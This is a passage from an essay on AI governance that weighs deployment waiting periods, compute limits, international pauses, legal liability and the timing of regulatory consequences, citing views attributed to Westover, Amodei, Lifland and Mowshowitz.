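The waiting period is practical because an official only has to check a date and whether the model is significantly more capable. Westover would go further, with a six-month wait or a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He compares waiting for evidence of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Like the old safety distances around gunpowder stores, these rules work without an estimate of the risk. But they also slow down companies whose models are harmless.

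Any consequence that delays a company by months gives it a reason to arrive at a figure just under the limit. The delay may also help competitors abroad. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Setting a tolerable risk level cannot resolve their disagreement about how long safety research needs.

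Legal liability is another possible consequence. Amodei says complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability cannot ensure safety by itself. It works best for damage a company can afford to pay for, and in the worst cases there might be no company left to sue or no court left to hear the case.

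The timing of the consequence matters as much as its severity, as it does for homes near hazardous sites. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall copies that were stolen or published for download. Some of the danger also comes before release, while the company uses the model for its own research. A rule that applied only to commercial releases would come too late for these cases.
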